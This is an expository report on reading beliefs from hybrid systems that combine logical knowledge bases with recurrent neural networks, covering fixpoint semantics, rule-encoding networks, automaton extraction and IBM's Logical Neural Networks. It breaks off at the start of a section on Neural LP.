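# Logical knowledge bases combined with recurrent neural networks: what can be read from the system

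## What a logical knowledge base, a recurrent state and a readable belief are

A logical knowledge base is a store of explicit facts and if-then rules that a program can use to derive more facts. A recurrent neural network is a learned program that works through a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its recurrent state, from each step to the next. Hybrid AI systems contain both, or combine a learned state with something structured like a knowledge base. Anyone who knows the notation can read the contents of a knowledge base, but nobody can tell what a state represents just by looking at its several hundred decimal numbers.

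A hybrid may act on both its knowledge base and its recurrent state. Suppose a household robot's knowledge base has an entry that lists the carrot as being in the fridge. A person who reads the entry learns what the knowledge base contains, but not whether the network that steers the robot carries the same information, contrary information, or much more.

### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

Here is a small kitchen, with five facts and one rule:

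```
in(carrot, fridge)
in(fridge, kitchen)
in(knife, drawer)
in(drawer, kitchen)
in(kitchen, house)

in(X, Z) ← in(X, Y), in(Y, Z)
```

Each of the first five lines is a fact, written as a ground atom, which is a relation applied to named things. The last line is a rule, with its conclusion to the left of the arrow and its conditions to the right. The capital letters are variables, so the rule means that for any X, Y and Z, if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z. A clause with a single atom as its conclusion and no negation among its conditions is called a definite clause, and a fact is a definite clause with no conditions. Because every fact here has the form "entity, relation, entity", the five facts also make up a knowledge graph, which can be drawn as six dots joined by five arrows.

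What does this knowledge base hold? It holds the five facts, plainly, but it also seems to hold that the carrot is in the house, which nobody typed in. Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, a set of lecture notes from Imperial College London, gives the standard way of making this exact. Every program P has an immediate consequence operator, T_P, which takes a set of atoms I and returns whatever the clauses yield from I in a single step. An atom belongs to T_P(I) exactly when some clause of P, with names put in for its variables, has that atom as its conclusion and has all its conditions in I. Start from the empty set and apply the operator again and again:

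| Application | New atoms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the five facts, which have no conditions to meet | 5 |
| 2 | in(carrot, kitchen), in(knife, kitchen), in(fridge, house), in(drawer, house) | 9 |
| 3 | in(carrot, house), in(knife, house) | 11 |
| 4 | none | 11 |

A set that the operator returns unchanged is a fixpoint, and the eleven atoms are this program's smallest, or least, fixpoint. Sergot credits Van Emden and Kowalski's *The semantics of predicate logic as a programming language* (1976) with the central theorem that, for definite clauses, the least fixpoint contains exactly the ground atoms that follow logically from the program. So "what the knowledge base holds" has a precise meaning and can be found by a mechanical procedure. Six names and one two-place relation allow 36 possible atoms, of which the program yields eleven. The fixpoint does not determine whether to count the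 other 25 as false or unknown.

This no longer holds when rules can contain negation. For example, a rule might say that a thing is warm if it is in the kitchen and not in the fridge, where "not" means that the current set lacks the atom. Given only that the carrot is in the kitchen, the operator returns that the carrot is warm. If the set also says that the carrot is in the fridge, the operator no longer returns that conclusion. Because adding information can remove conclusions, a program may have no fixpoint or several minimal ones, as Sergot shows. His smallest example of the problem is the pair of rules "p if not q" and "q if not p". From the empty set the operator returns both atoms, and from both atoms it returns the empty set, so it alternates between the two forever, even though {p} and {q} are both fixpoints. A person can therefore read and understand the rules without knowing what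 the system concludes, because that depends on which fixpoint it adopts.

### The recurrent state

A recurrent network has no list of clauses. It has an update:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t (such as a word or a camera frame), h_{t-1} is the state from the previous step, and f is a function whose weights are learned in training. A common choice is h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The same f applies at every step. If the robot saw someone put the carrot away at step 1, uses that information at step 50, and has no other memory, then h has carried the information between those steps.

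It is natural to go looking for the carrot in h, and to hope that coordinate 17, perhaps, is high when the carrot is in the fridge and low otherwise. Nothing in the equation requires this. Suppose a network tracks two facts, a (the carrot is in the fridge) and b (the fridge door is open), each 1 when true and 0 when false. One network might store them as they are. Another might store their sum and their difference:

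| a | b | First coordinate, a + b | Second coordinate, a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the second network, a first coordinate of 1 doesn't determine whether the carrot is in the fridge, and neither does a second coordinate of 0. The network has still lost no information, and half the sum of the two coordinates is exactly a. The fact lies along a direction in the state space that isn't parallel to either axis.

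The same point applies to any recurrent network. For any invertible matrix R, we can define a new state g_t = R h_t. The update becomes g_t = R f(R⁻¹ g_{t-1}, x_t), and if the output stage also undoes R, the new network gives the same outputs as the old one on every sequence of inputs. Each new coordinate may mix many of the old ones, so input-output behaviour alone cannot show that a given coordinate stands for a given fact. Some coordinates may still do so. A function like tanh acts on each coordinate separately, which makes some coordinate systems more convenient than others, and training may happen to line up a fact with an axis, though one would have to check whether it had.

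A recurrent network may also have to represent many more things than its state has coordinates. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an example from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers took the vector at one middle layer, which Chalmers roughly estimates at somewhat over 10,000 numbers, and trained a second network to re-express it using 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time. A little under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, though Claude itself did much of the interpreting. Claude is a transformer, not a recurrent network, so this is evidence by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a fixed-length vector has to represent whatever the system keeps track of.

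### Symbolic or neural, twice over

A state and the rule that updates it are two different things, and either one may be readable without the other. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, use this to place their own system, a program that takes a sequence of sensor readings and constructs a symbolic theory to explain it. Evans and colleagues describe three kinds of model. In one, the state is a vector and the update is a matter of neural weights, and it is hard to tell what the system has learned. In another, the state is symbolic but a neural network updates it, so that a person can see which state the system is in without seeing why it moved there. In their own, both parts are symbolic. The division leaves room for a fourth combination, which they do not discuss:

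| | Neural update rule | Symbolic update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vector state | an ordinary recurrent network | a network whose weights encode written rules |
| Symbolic state | readable state, unreadable transitions | the Apperception Engine |

Unlike the recurrent update h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), the update in the Apperception Engine is fully symbolic. The state at each step is a set of ground atoms. Under a causal rule, if certain atoms hold now, another atom holds at the next step. Constraints define which atoms exclude each other, and a frame axiom keeps every atom in place until an incompatible one arrives. For example, the kitchen might have a causal rule that heated things become cooked and a constraint that everything is either raw or cooked, but never both. If the carrot is raw and heated at one step, the rule makes it cooked at the next, and the constraint means it is no longer raw.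 It is still heated because no incompatible atom has arrived. Anyone can inspect the axiom that makes atoms persist. A recurrent network has no such axiom, so if the carrot's location survives fifty steps, that is because training happened to produce weights that preserve it.

The fully symbolic approach has limits. Evans and colleagues worked with sensory sequences of less than 300 bits, and the readings had to be divided into discrete atoms before they reached the engine. They also concede that a learned program becomes harder to read as it grows and fills with machine-invented predicates, though they think even a large one is easier to follow than a block of floating-point numbers. An earlier paper on the engine, *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), mentions an extension in which a neural network sorts raw continuous input into the categories the engine needs. This extension allows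 a wider range of input, but it puts an unreadable component underneath the readable theory.

Most hybrids do not fit a single cell of the table, because they keep a vector state and a symbolic store side by side. How designers couple the two determines what a reader can learn from the system. They may build the logic into the network, choosing weights so that a pass through the network applies T_P and the recurrent loop approaches the fixpoint. A semantic encoding, which is a stated mapping between network states and sets of atoms, then lets a reader translate between them. Designers may instead leave the store outside and train a network to read it, so that a reader can see the facts but not how the network chooses among them. A network may also write the store, as in GATA, an agent for text-based games that produces a graph of its surroundings from a recurrent state. That state may carry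 information that never reaches the graph. Finally, a network's outputs may feed a fixed logical theory. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of DeepProbLog, which treats the outputs of neural networks as predicates inside a probabilistic logic program. For example, a classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability that the object is a carrot, which the rules then use. A reader can inspect every rule in such a system and still not know what in the photograph led the classifier to identify a carrot.

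### What it takes to read off a belief

"Propositional interpretability" is Chalmers's term for explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, for example that it is hot outside. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.5.

He insists on propositions because lists of concepts leave too much open. Suppose an investigator finds the patterns for *carrot* and *fridge* active together in the robot's state. The robot may have registered that the carrot is in the fridge, or that the fridge contains no carrot. He insists on attitudes for a similar reason. Even if the investigator knows that the proposition is "the carrot is in the fridge", the robot may be treating it as how things are or as how things should be. In the first case it opens the fridge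 to fetch the carrot, and in the second it looks for the carrot elsewhere so that it can put it away. A knowledge base resolves the first ambiguity by its notation, and the second by the convention that entries in its list of facts describe how things are.

In this report, "belief" means information that a system carries about its world and acts on. This thin sense follows Chalmers, who responds to the objection that only minds have beliefs by proposing generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, has no mind on most views, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Some sceptics object that a language model cannot have beliefs even in this sense, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system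 earns the reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things.

Chalmers's ideal is thought logging, a record of all of a system's attitudes as they change over time. He recognizes that the full record may be infinite, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. In the kitchen example, five stored facts stand for eleven, and a richer language would turn the eleven into infinitely many. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are currently active, or only the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion. Any demand for a complete account needs a similar restriction, for example to where the things in the kitchen are. On Chalmers's account, a network's activations encode what is active now and its weights encode standing beliefs. A perfect reading of the robot's recurrent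 state could therefore still miss standing beliefs encoded in its weights, such as that carrots keep longer in the cold.

Philosophical theories of mental content mostly draw on two ideas, which can help establish whether a pattern in a network represents that the carrot is in the fridge. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, its content depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Chalmers reports wide agreement that neither idea is enough alone. Machine learning researchers look for evidence of information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a stated fact from a network's internal numbers, and for evidence of use by intervening on those numbers. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues did both on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their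 probes recovered which tiles lay on which squares, and when they altered the internal pattern to encode a white tile in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into four criteria for whether a representation in a language model counts as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

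Accuracy is first on their list. What one decodes should be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. They consider this necessary but far from sufficient. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that scored well at separating true sentences from false ones, on data that contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which shows that the probes had not been detecting truth.

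Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs fit together and survive rephrasing, so a model credited with "the cup is to the right of the dog" must also be credited with "the dog is to the left of the cup". Many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, and one of their examples is being what most Westerners believe. Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. As some weak evidence against current models, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations could differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Use requires that the model rely on the representation in producing its output, which can be tested by changing the representation and checking whether performance degrades in the right way. If an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas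 help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use. They admit that the test is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effects depend on everything else going on in the system.

A knowledge base of definite clauses largely meets the criteria of coherence and uniformity because of its notation. Definite clauses cannot contradict one another because they cannot express negation, and the same notation covers facts on unrelated subjects. The network beside the knowledge base need not be coherent or uniform, so these two criteria tell us less about the rest of the hybrid than accuracy and use do. Accuracy depends on who or what writes the facts, and use depends on whether the network consults them.

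Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how beliefs should cohere over time. They can do so because a standard language model starts each conversation afresh. The question matters for a recurrent state, which exists to carry information from one step to the next. If a reading found the carrot in the fridge at step 10, nowhere at step 11 and in the fridge again at step 12, the inconsistency would cast doubt on the reading, even if each step looked fine by itself.

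### Four questions

Belle and Marcus count explainability among the problems to which neuro-symbolic systems, the broad family that includes these hybrids, offer potential solutions, and they contrast such systems with neural networks that work as black boxes. They present no experiment that checks a readable part against the network beside it, and they concede that networks may learn properties other than the intended ones. Their claim is the one to test, and these questions, put to each system in turn, test it:

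1. Is the readable account complete? That is, does it include everything that the system holds, within its subject?
2. Is it sound? That is, does the system itself hold everything in the account?
3. Do the symbols mean what their names say?
4. Does editing the account change the system's behaviour as expected?

A readable account is whatever a person inspects, whether stored facts, rules, a graph or a sentence. It is faithful if it is both sound and complete. Soundness here concerns the account's match with the system, while accuracy, in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, concerns the match with the world. If the robot wrongly takes the carrot to be in the drawer, a sound account still records it as being in the drawer.

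With no network attached, the kitchen program's clauses and fixpoint are a complete and sound account of the system, because it contains nothing else. A reader can also work out the effect of an edit by hand before making it. For example, deleting the fact that the fridge is in the kitchen removes four of the eleven atoms, those that place the fridge and the carrot in the kitchen and in the house.

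Even the bare program, however, does not determine what its symbols mean. Every derivation still works if "carrot" is replaced by "c17" throughout. In the interpretations that Sergot uses for his theorems, a name denotes itself, so "carrot" stands for the word "carrot", not the vegetable. The link to vegetables has to come from outside the program, either from a person who enters the facts or from a classifier that identifies what is on the shelf. A classifier that learns only from whether the final answers are correct may attach "carrot" to something else that happens to produce correct answers, an error known as a reasoning shortcut.

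Once the system includes a network, the answers can differ. Suppose the robot's graph correctly lists every location that the network carries, but the network computes each action from its own vector without using the graph. The graph is faithful, but if a person moves the carrot from the fridge to the drawer in the graph, the robot will still walk to the fridge. Or suppose the robot always goes where an edit places the "carrot", but "carrot" has come to mean anything orange. The robot may then bring back a satsuma.

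Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer show something like the failures of soundness and completeness. The written steps are in plain English, but Chalmers points out that they are often inaccurate about the internal process and very probably leave out much of it. He cites Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such text can give false reasons for a model's answer.

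Edits can also succeed only partly. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located the layer in a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it so that the model answered "Rome". The edit changed some related outputs, including travel advice for people who wanted to see the tower, but a prompt about a tower in Rome still failed to bring up the Eiffel Tower. A knowledge base uses the same atom to answer where the Eiffel Tower is and which tower is in Rome, so a single edit changes both answers.

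## Logic programs built into recurrent networks

In 1994 Hölldobler and Kalinke published a method for encoding a logic program in the connections of a network. It rests on a result from 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts showed that units that are either on or off can act as "and", "or" and "not", and that networks of these units can do whatever a finite state machine does (Bader and Hitzler, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, 2005).

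### One unit per atom, one unit per clause

Hölldobler and Kalinke's network computes the immediate consequence operator T_P. The construction starts from a propositional program, which is one without variables, such as this one about the carrot:

```
fridge ←
power ←
cold ← fridge, power
cold ← cellar
fresh ← cold
```

The carrot is in the fridge and the power is on. It is cold if it is in the fridge with the power on, or if it is in the cellar, and it stays fresh if it is cold. The input layer has one unit for each of the five atoms, and so does the output layer. Between them sits a hidden layer with one unit per clause. A unit is on (1) when the signals reaching it add up to at least its threshold, and otherwise off (0). All weights can be 1, with these thresholds in the hidden layer:

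| Hidden unit for | Receives signals from | Threshold | Sends its signal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge ← | nothing | 0 | fridge |
| power ← | nothing | 0 | power |
| cold ← fridge, power | fridge, power | 2 | cold |
| cold ← cellar | cellar | 1 | cold |
| fresh ← cold | cold | 1 | fresh |

A clause with k conditions gets threshold k, so its hidden unit is an "and". Facts have no conditions, and their units are always on. Each output unit has threshold 1, which makes it an "or" over all the clauses that share its conclusion. A further connection carries each output back to the input unit for the same atom, and this loop makes the network recurrent. With every atom off at the start, the passes go like this:

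| Pass | fridge | power | cellar | cold | fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each pass through the network applies T_P once, and the network settles at the least fixpoint. No new input arrives between passes, so each pass is a step of deduction, whereas a robot's recurrent network takes in a new camera frame at each step. It matters when one reads the state, because after the first pass the fridge and power units are on and the cold unit is off, which violates the third clause.

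Bader and Hitzler report that some propositional programs need a hidden layer, and that three layers suffice for all of them. A small change to the example shows why two layers can fail. Suppose the carrot is cold only if it is in the fridge with the power on, or in the cellar in winter. Without a hidden layer, the weights for fridge and power would together have to reach the cold unit's threshold θ, and so would the weights for cellar and winter, so all four would add up to at least 2θ. But fridge and cellar together must stay below θ, and so must power and winter, so the same four weights would also have to add up to less than 2θ, which is a contradiction.

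The four questions have good answers for the network as built. The atoms that are on in the settled state are exactly the conclusions the system has reached, and the hidden units match the clauses one for one. Edits also work if they are made in the right place. If someone switches the cellar unit on by hand, it goes off again at the next pass, because no clause concludes that the carrot is in the cellar. Removing the hidden unit for "power ←" has a lasting effect. Power goes off at the next pass, cold at the one after, and then fresh. Only the meaning of the symbols remains open, as it did for the bare program.

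Programs with variables need larger networks. The kitchen program from earlier had six names and a rule with three variables, so writing the rule out for every choice of names gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 clauses. With the five facts, that makes 221 hidden units between two layers of 36. Writing out the rule also introduces loops. If the network starts with all 36 atoms on, every atom supports itself through some clause, so they all stay on, including the atom for "the house is in the carrot". If the network starts with every atom off, it reaches the eleven intended atoms. Bader and Hitzler say that the feedback recovers a program's semantics under certain restrictions on the program's form. Our five-clause carrot program has no loops, and its network settles at the same state from any start.

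### When a network counts as encoding a knowledge base

Other designers have put logic into networks differently, for example by making the models of a knowledge base the minima of an energy function. They tended to define success in different ways. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) offers a common definition, called semantic encoding. It relies on interpretations, which assign true or false to every atom, and on models of a knowledge base, which are interpretations that make the whole knowledge base true.

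The definition uses a map i from each state of the network to a set of interpretations. In the simplest case, each unit stands for one atom, and the atom is true when the unit is on. Applying i to every state that the network keeps approaching or returning to in the long run gives a collection of sets, which are combined into a single set, M_N. The combination is a union if each state determines the truth of every relevant atom, and an intersection if each state determines the truth of only some of them. The network is a neural model of the knowledge base if M_N is not empty and every interpretation in it is a model of the knowledge base. It is a semantic encoding if, in addition, a sentence follows from the knowledge base exactly when it is true in every interpretation in M_N.

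The first example is the knowledge base "A and B, or neither". The network has two on-off units. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and one of −1.5 from the other unit, and it switches on when its total is 0 or more.

| State (A, B) | Total at A | Total at B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

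From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). These states are the two models of the knowledge base, so the network is a semantic encoding of it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see alternately as pointing outward and inward. Someone who looked at the network once would report that A and B are both true, or that both are false. Either report would overstate what the network represents, which is only that A and B have the same truth value. A network that always settled at (1, 1) would be a neural model of the same knowledge base, since (1, 1) satisfies it, but not a semantic encoding, because "A" would be true throughout M_N but doesn't follow from the knowledge base.

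Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that a network built by Hölldobler and Kalinke's construction, or a related one, encodes its program if three conditions hold. Every model of the program must correspond to some network state, both the network and T_P must always converge, and i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x)) must hold for every state x, where N(x) is the state after an update. The equation means that updating the network and then reading its state gives the same result as reading the state first and then applying the program's rules.

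All of this depends on which maps i we allow. With no restriction on i, a network with a single stable state encodes any knowledge base, since we can declare that the state stands for all of that knowledge base's models. Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite Putnam's argument that, if the choice of mapping is similarly free, every physical system implements every automaton. They ask for a map that preserves some structure but set no general rule for what that requires. This is a gap in the definition, though perhaps an unavoidable one. If we scramble a network's coordinates with an invertible matrix, as in the earlier two-fact example, the scrambled network is still a semantic encoding under a correspondingly scrambled map, provided we allow that map. The unit-per-atom map is attractive because it leaves little room to build the knowledge base into the map itself.

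The map also leaves out hidden units. In another of their examples, one hidden unit is used for both rules "C if A" and "C if B", and turns on when either A or B does. A person can read A, B and C from the network without interpreting the hidden unit. Leaving it out is harmless while the designer's wiring is in place, but once training can change the weights, hidden units may come to carry information that the map doesn't include.

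### What training does to the rules

Backpropagation adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, which can't be usefully calculated when units jump from off to on. In 1999 d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha therefore replaced the on-off units with smooth ones in a system called CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming). *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) describes how CILP builds a network. It still makes one hidden unit per clause. A plain condition gets a connection of weight W, a negated condition gets one of weight −W, and feedback connections have weight 1. The function f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1 keeps outputs between −1 and 1. An output above some cutoff counts as true, one below minus the cutoff as false, and anything between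 as unknown.

The weights have to be large enough that the smoothed units still compute the logic correctly. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, the hidden unit for "cold if fridge and power" reliably computes "and" if it has two weights of 5 and a threshold of 3.75. If both inputs count as true, the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by more than 1.25, and the output is above 0.55. If either counts as false, the sum falls short by more than 1.25, and the output is below −0.55.

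Now suppose that training on examples shifts the two weights to 7 and 2, and leaves the threshold alone:

| fridge | power | Weighted sum minus threshold | Output | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.25 | 0.99 | true |
| 1 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.55 | true |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.84 | true |
| 0.6 | −1 | −1.55 | −0.65 | false |

The inputs in the second and fourth rows have the same truth values, with the carrot in the fridge and the power off, yet the unit's output counts as true in one row and false in the other. No rule about true and false atoms gives both results, so we can't replace "fridge and power" with another such rule that describes the unit. The unit is still labelled "cold if fridge and power", and nothing in the network marks the label as out of date.

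People who build these systems expect training to move a network away from its original rules. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which one translates background knowledge into the network, trains it on examples, runs it, and extracts symbolic knowledge from it again. The cycle includes the last step because training produces behaviour that the original rules don't describe. KBANN, an earlier system by Towell and Shavlik, also starts from rules and trains the resulting network, whose units may no longer behave as logical gates afterwards.

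A unit with 36 input atoms has about 69 billion combinations of true and false inputs. One could in principle test them all, but the table shows that this would still miss what happens at intermediate values. Practical extraction methods have to take shortcuts, which can make the extracted rules less faithful to the system. This happened with rules extracted from Neural LP, in which a recurrent controller reads a knowledge base. CILP++, the successor to CILP, handles relations between objects, and França and colleagues found it about as accurate as Aleph, an established rule learner, and generally faster. They say that CILP's extraction algorithm could be applied to CILP++, but the route to first-order rules that they describe as available at the time used a decision-tree learner in place of the network.

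Even when a network computes T_P perfectly, its rules can also be hard to extract. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) discuss a construction by Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler for first-order programs, which adds a hidden unit for every possible combination of the atoms under consideration, or 2^n units for n atoms. Each unit stores the consequences of one combination, so the network is in effect a lookup table for the operator. Evans and Grefenstette point out that it is not at all obvious how to recover the program from the weights. A reader can still interpret the input and output units and see every conclusion, but has no rule that explains any of them.

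### Extracting an automaton

If a network was not built from rules, one can try to recover a finite automaton that accepts the same strings as the network. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, each marked as accepting or rejecting, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Such an automaton always exists for a network of n on-off units, because the network has only 2^n states. A network with real-valued units may need infinitely many states.

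In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed extracting an automaton from a recurrent network by dividing each coordinate of its hidden state into q equal intervals, treating each resulting box as a single state, and recording how the network moves between boxes. They demonstrated the method on networks with 8 hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tested it on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). Even with q = 2, a network with 50 hidden values has 2^50 boxes, or about 10^15. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not produced a complete automaton for any of the networks tested, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. These often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

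Weiss and colleagues devised an alternative that adds states to the automaton only when the network's behavior requires them. It uses Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Nobody has a practical way to answer this exactly for a trained network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, rougher one, made by dividing the network's state space into regions. When the two automata classify a string differently, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits a region and compares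 the automata again.

On seven small standard languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from networks of hidden size 100 in under 2 seconds each. For 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages, extraction with a 30-second limit recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, extraction stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

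At least one concrete input justifies each state in an extracted automaton, so the method never makes the network look more complicated than it is. It can make the network look simpler, because agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either agrees with the network. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such a guarantee to future work.

Extraction can show that a network has learned the wrong thing without showing what it learned instead. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or on 2,000 test strings. Extraction revealed within seconds that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method never arrived at a usable automaton for this network. After 178 seconds it produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and it ran out of time while refining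 it. Extraction is least likely to produce a readable account of networks that have learned the wrong thing, where one is most needed, and Weiss and colleagues found such networks "annoyingly frequent".

Even a perfectly extracted automaton would answer only some of the four questions. An automaton has numbered states and no atoms. If it matches the network on every string, it fully describes which strings the network accepts, but not what any state represents. It may also leave out information that the network carries but that never affects acceptance. The automaton is separate from the network, so editing it does not change the network.

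### Logical Neural Networks

One can restrict training so that the units always match the rules, instead of extracting the rules afterward. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020), from IBM, takes this approach. Its design has one neuron for each proposition and one for each "and", "or", "not" or "implies" in each formula. A formula such as "if fridge and power, then cold" has its own small tree of neurons, joined to other trees wherever they share a proposition. Researchers were still comparing this design in 2025 with language models that call a solver.

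Each neuron holds two numbers between 0 and 1, a lower and an upper bound on how true its formula is. The formula is true if both bounds are at least a chosen threshold α, and false if both are at most 1 − α. A lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 mean that the formula's truth is completely unknown. A lower bound above the upper one is a contradiction. In the kitchen program's fixpoint, an absent atom could be treated as either false or unknown, but here the bounds distinguish the two.

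Inference runs both up and down the trees. In one common real-valued logic, the truth of "if x then y" is 1 − x + y, capped at 1. Suppose the rule "if fridge then cold" has a lower bound of 1, and a camera reading gives "fridge" a lower bound of 0.9. Then "cold" must be at least 0.9. If the only evidence is instead a thermometer reading that gives "cold" an upper bound of 0.2, then "fridge" can be at most 0.2. Bounds can only tighten, so the process cannot oscillate as the two-unit network above does. Riegel and colleagues prove that the process converges.

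Given input from both the camera and the thermometer, the network's bounds on "cold" contradict each other, since the lower bound is 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.2. The same conflict appears at "fridge" and at the rule. Training discourages such conflicts by adding the excess of lower bounds over upper bounds to the loss, but this penalty doesn't determine what should change. Lowering the rule's bound to 0.3 would remove all three conflicts, and so would distrusting one of the instruments.

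Riegel and colleagues tried this on a small standard problem about eight people, their friendships, smoking and cancer. With eight general rules, the data produced 121 contradictions, nearly all from two rules, and training removed them all by loosening the bounds on rules and facts. In a run with five of the rules, the lower bound on "smokers get cancer" ended at 57%. Training therefore changes the knowledge base that the designers wrote, but readers can see the change as a number beside the rule it concerns, which they can't do with CILP's shifted weights.

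To keep a neuron faithful to its connective, training has to respect limits on the weights. For an "or" with n inputs, weights w_i and bias β, there are two:

α·w_i − β + 1 ≥ α for each input i

(1 − α)·(w_1 + … + w_n) − β + 1 ≤ 1 − α

The first makes the output true whenever any input is true, even if all the others are 0. The second makes the output false whenever all the inputs are false. Between the two thresholds, the neuron's behavior can be learned, and *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) describes α as controlling the size of this region.

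The first inequality requires each weight to be at least (β + α − 1)/α, and the second caps the sum of the weights at (β − α)/(1 − α). For a formula with n conditions, both can hold only if α is greater than n/(n + 1). An "or" over nine conditions therefore needs α above 0.9, and its behaviour is guaranteed only for inputs above 0.9 or below 0.1. The more conditions a formula has, the narrower the range of inputs for which its neuron is guaranteed to follow the formula. The weights also can't reach zero, so the network can't learn that a condition is irrelevant. Riegel and colleagues get around this with an activation function whose bends move as the weights change. It gives clear-cut outputs for clear-cut inputs without the constraints, and it lets weights fall to zero. A condition with weight zero still appears in the formula, so a reader has to check the weights too.

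The network can also converge without finding everything that follows from its knowledge. For example, "fridge or not fridge" is certainly true, but when nothing is known about the fridge, both halves have bounds of 0 and 1, so the upward pass gives the whole formula bounds of 0 and 1 as well. The neuron for "or" receives two unknowns and has no record that one is the negation of the other. For the version that treats the bounds as probabilities, Riegel and colleagues prove that the computed range always contains the correct one if the initial knowledge is consistent, though the computed range may be wider than necessary. A companion paper, *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020), gives a different algorithm and proves that, for a family of logics that includes this one, it derives everything that follows and nothing else. The paper presents the algorithm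 as a baseline and as a proof that such inference is possible.

The evidence on scale comes from the designers' own test, which loaded a synthetic dataset about one university, with 102,707 facts, into a network of 257 nodes. The network converged in three passes and answered 14 test queries with no errors or omissions. One of three conventional reasoners did the same, while the other two found 72% and 78% of the answers on average. The node count somewhat understates the network's size, because each neuron for a formula with variables keeps a table with a row for each combination of names. In the kitchen example, the single neuron for "in" could need 36 rows, and the neuron for the rule 216, so the tables grow here as the number of units does in Hölldobler and Kalinke's method.

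The other large test used a library of more than 22,000 theorem-proving problems. Riegel and colleagues took the 937 on common-sense reasoning and excluded those with functions or equality, which the network could not handle. The network proved all 25 remaining problems within seconds. Neither large test involved learning from noisy data, and the one experiment that did involved eight people. None of the three experiments compared the constrained network with an ordinary one trained on the same task, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by keeping the neurons readable.

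## Neural LP: a recurrent controller that reads a knowledge base

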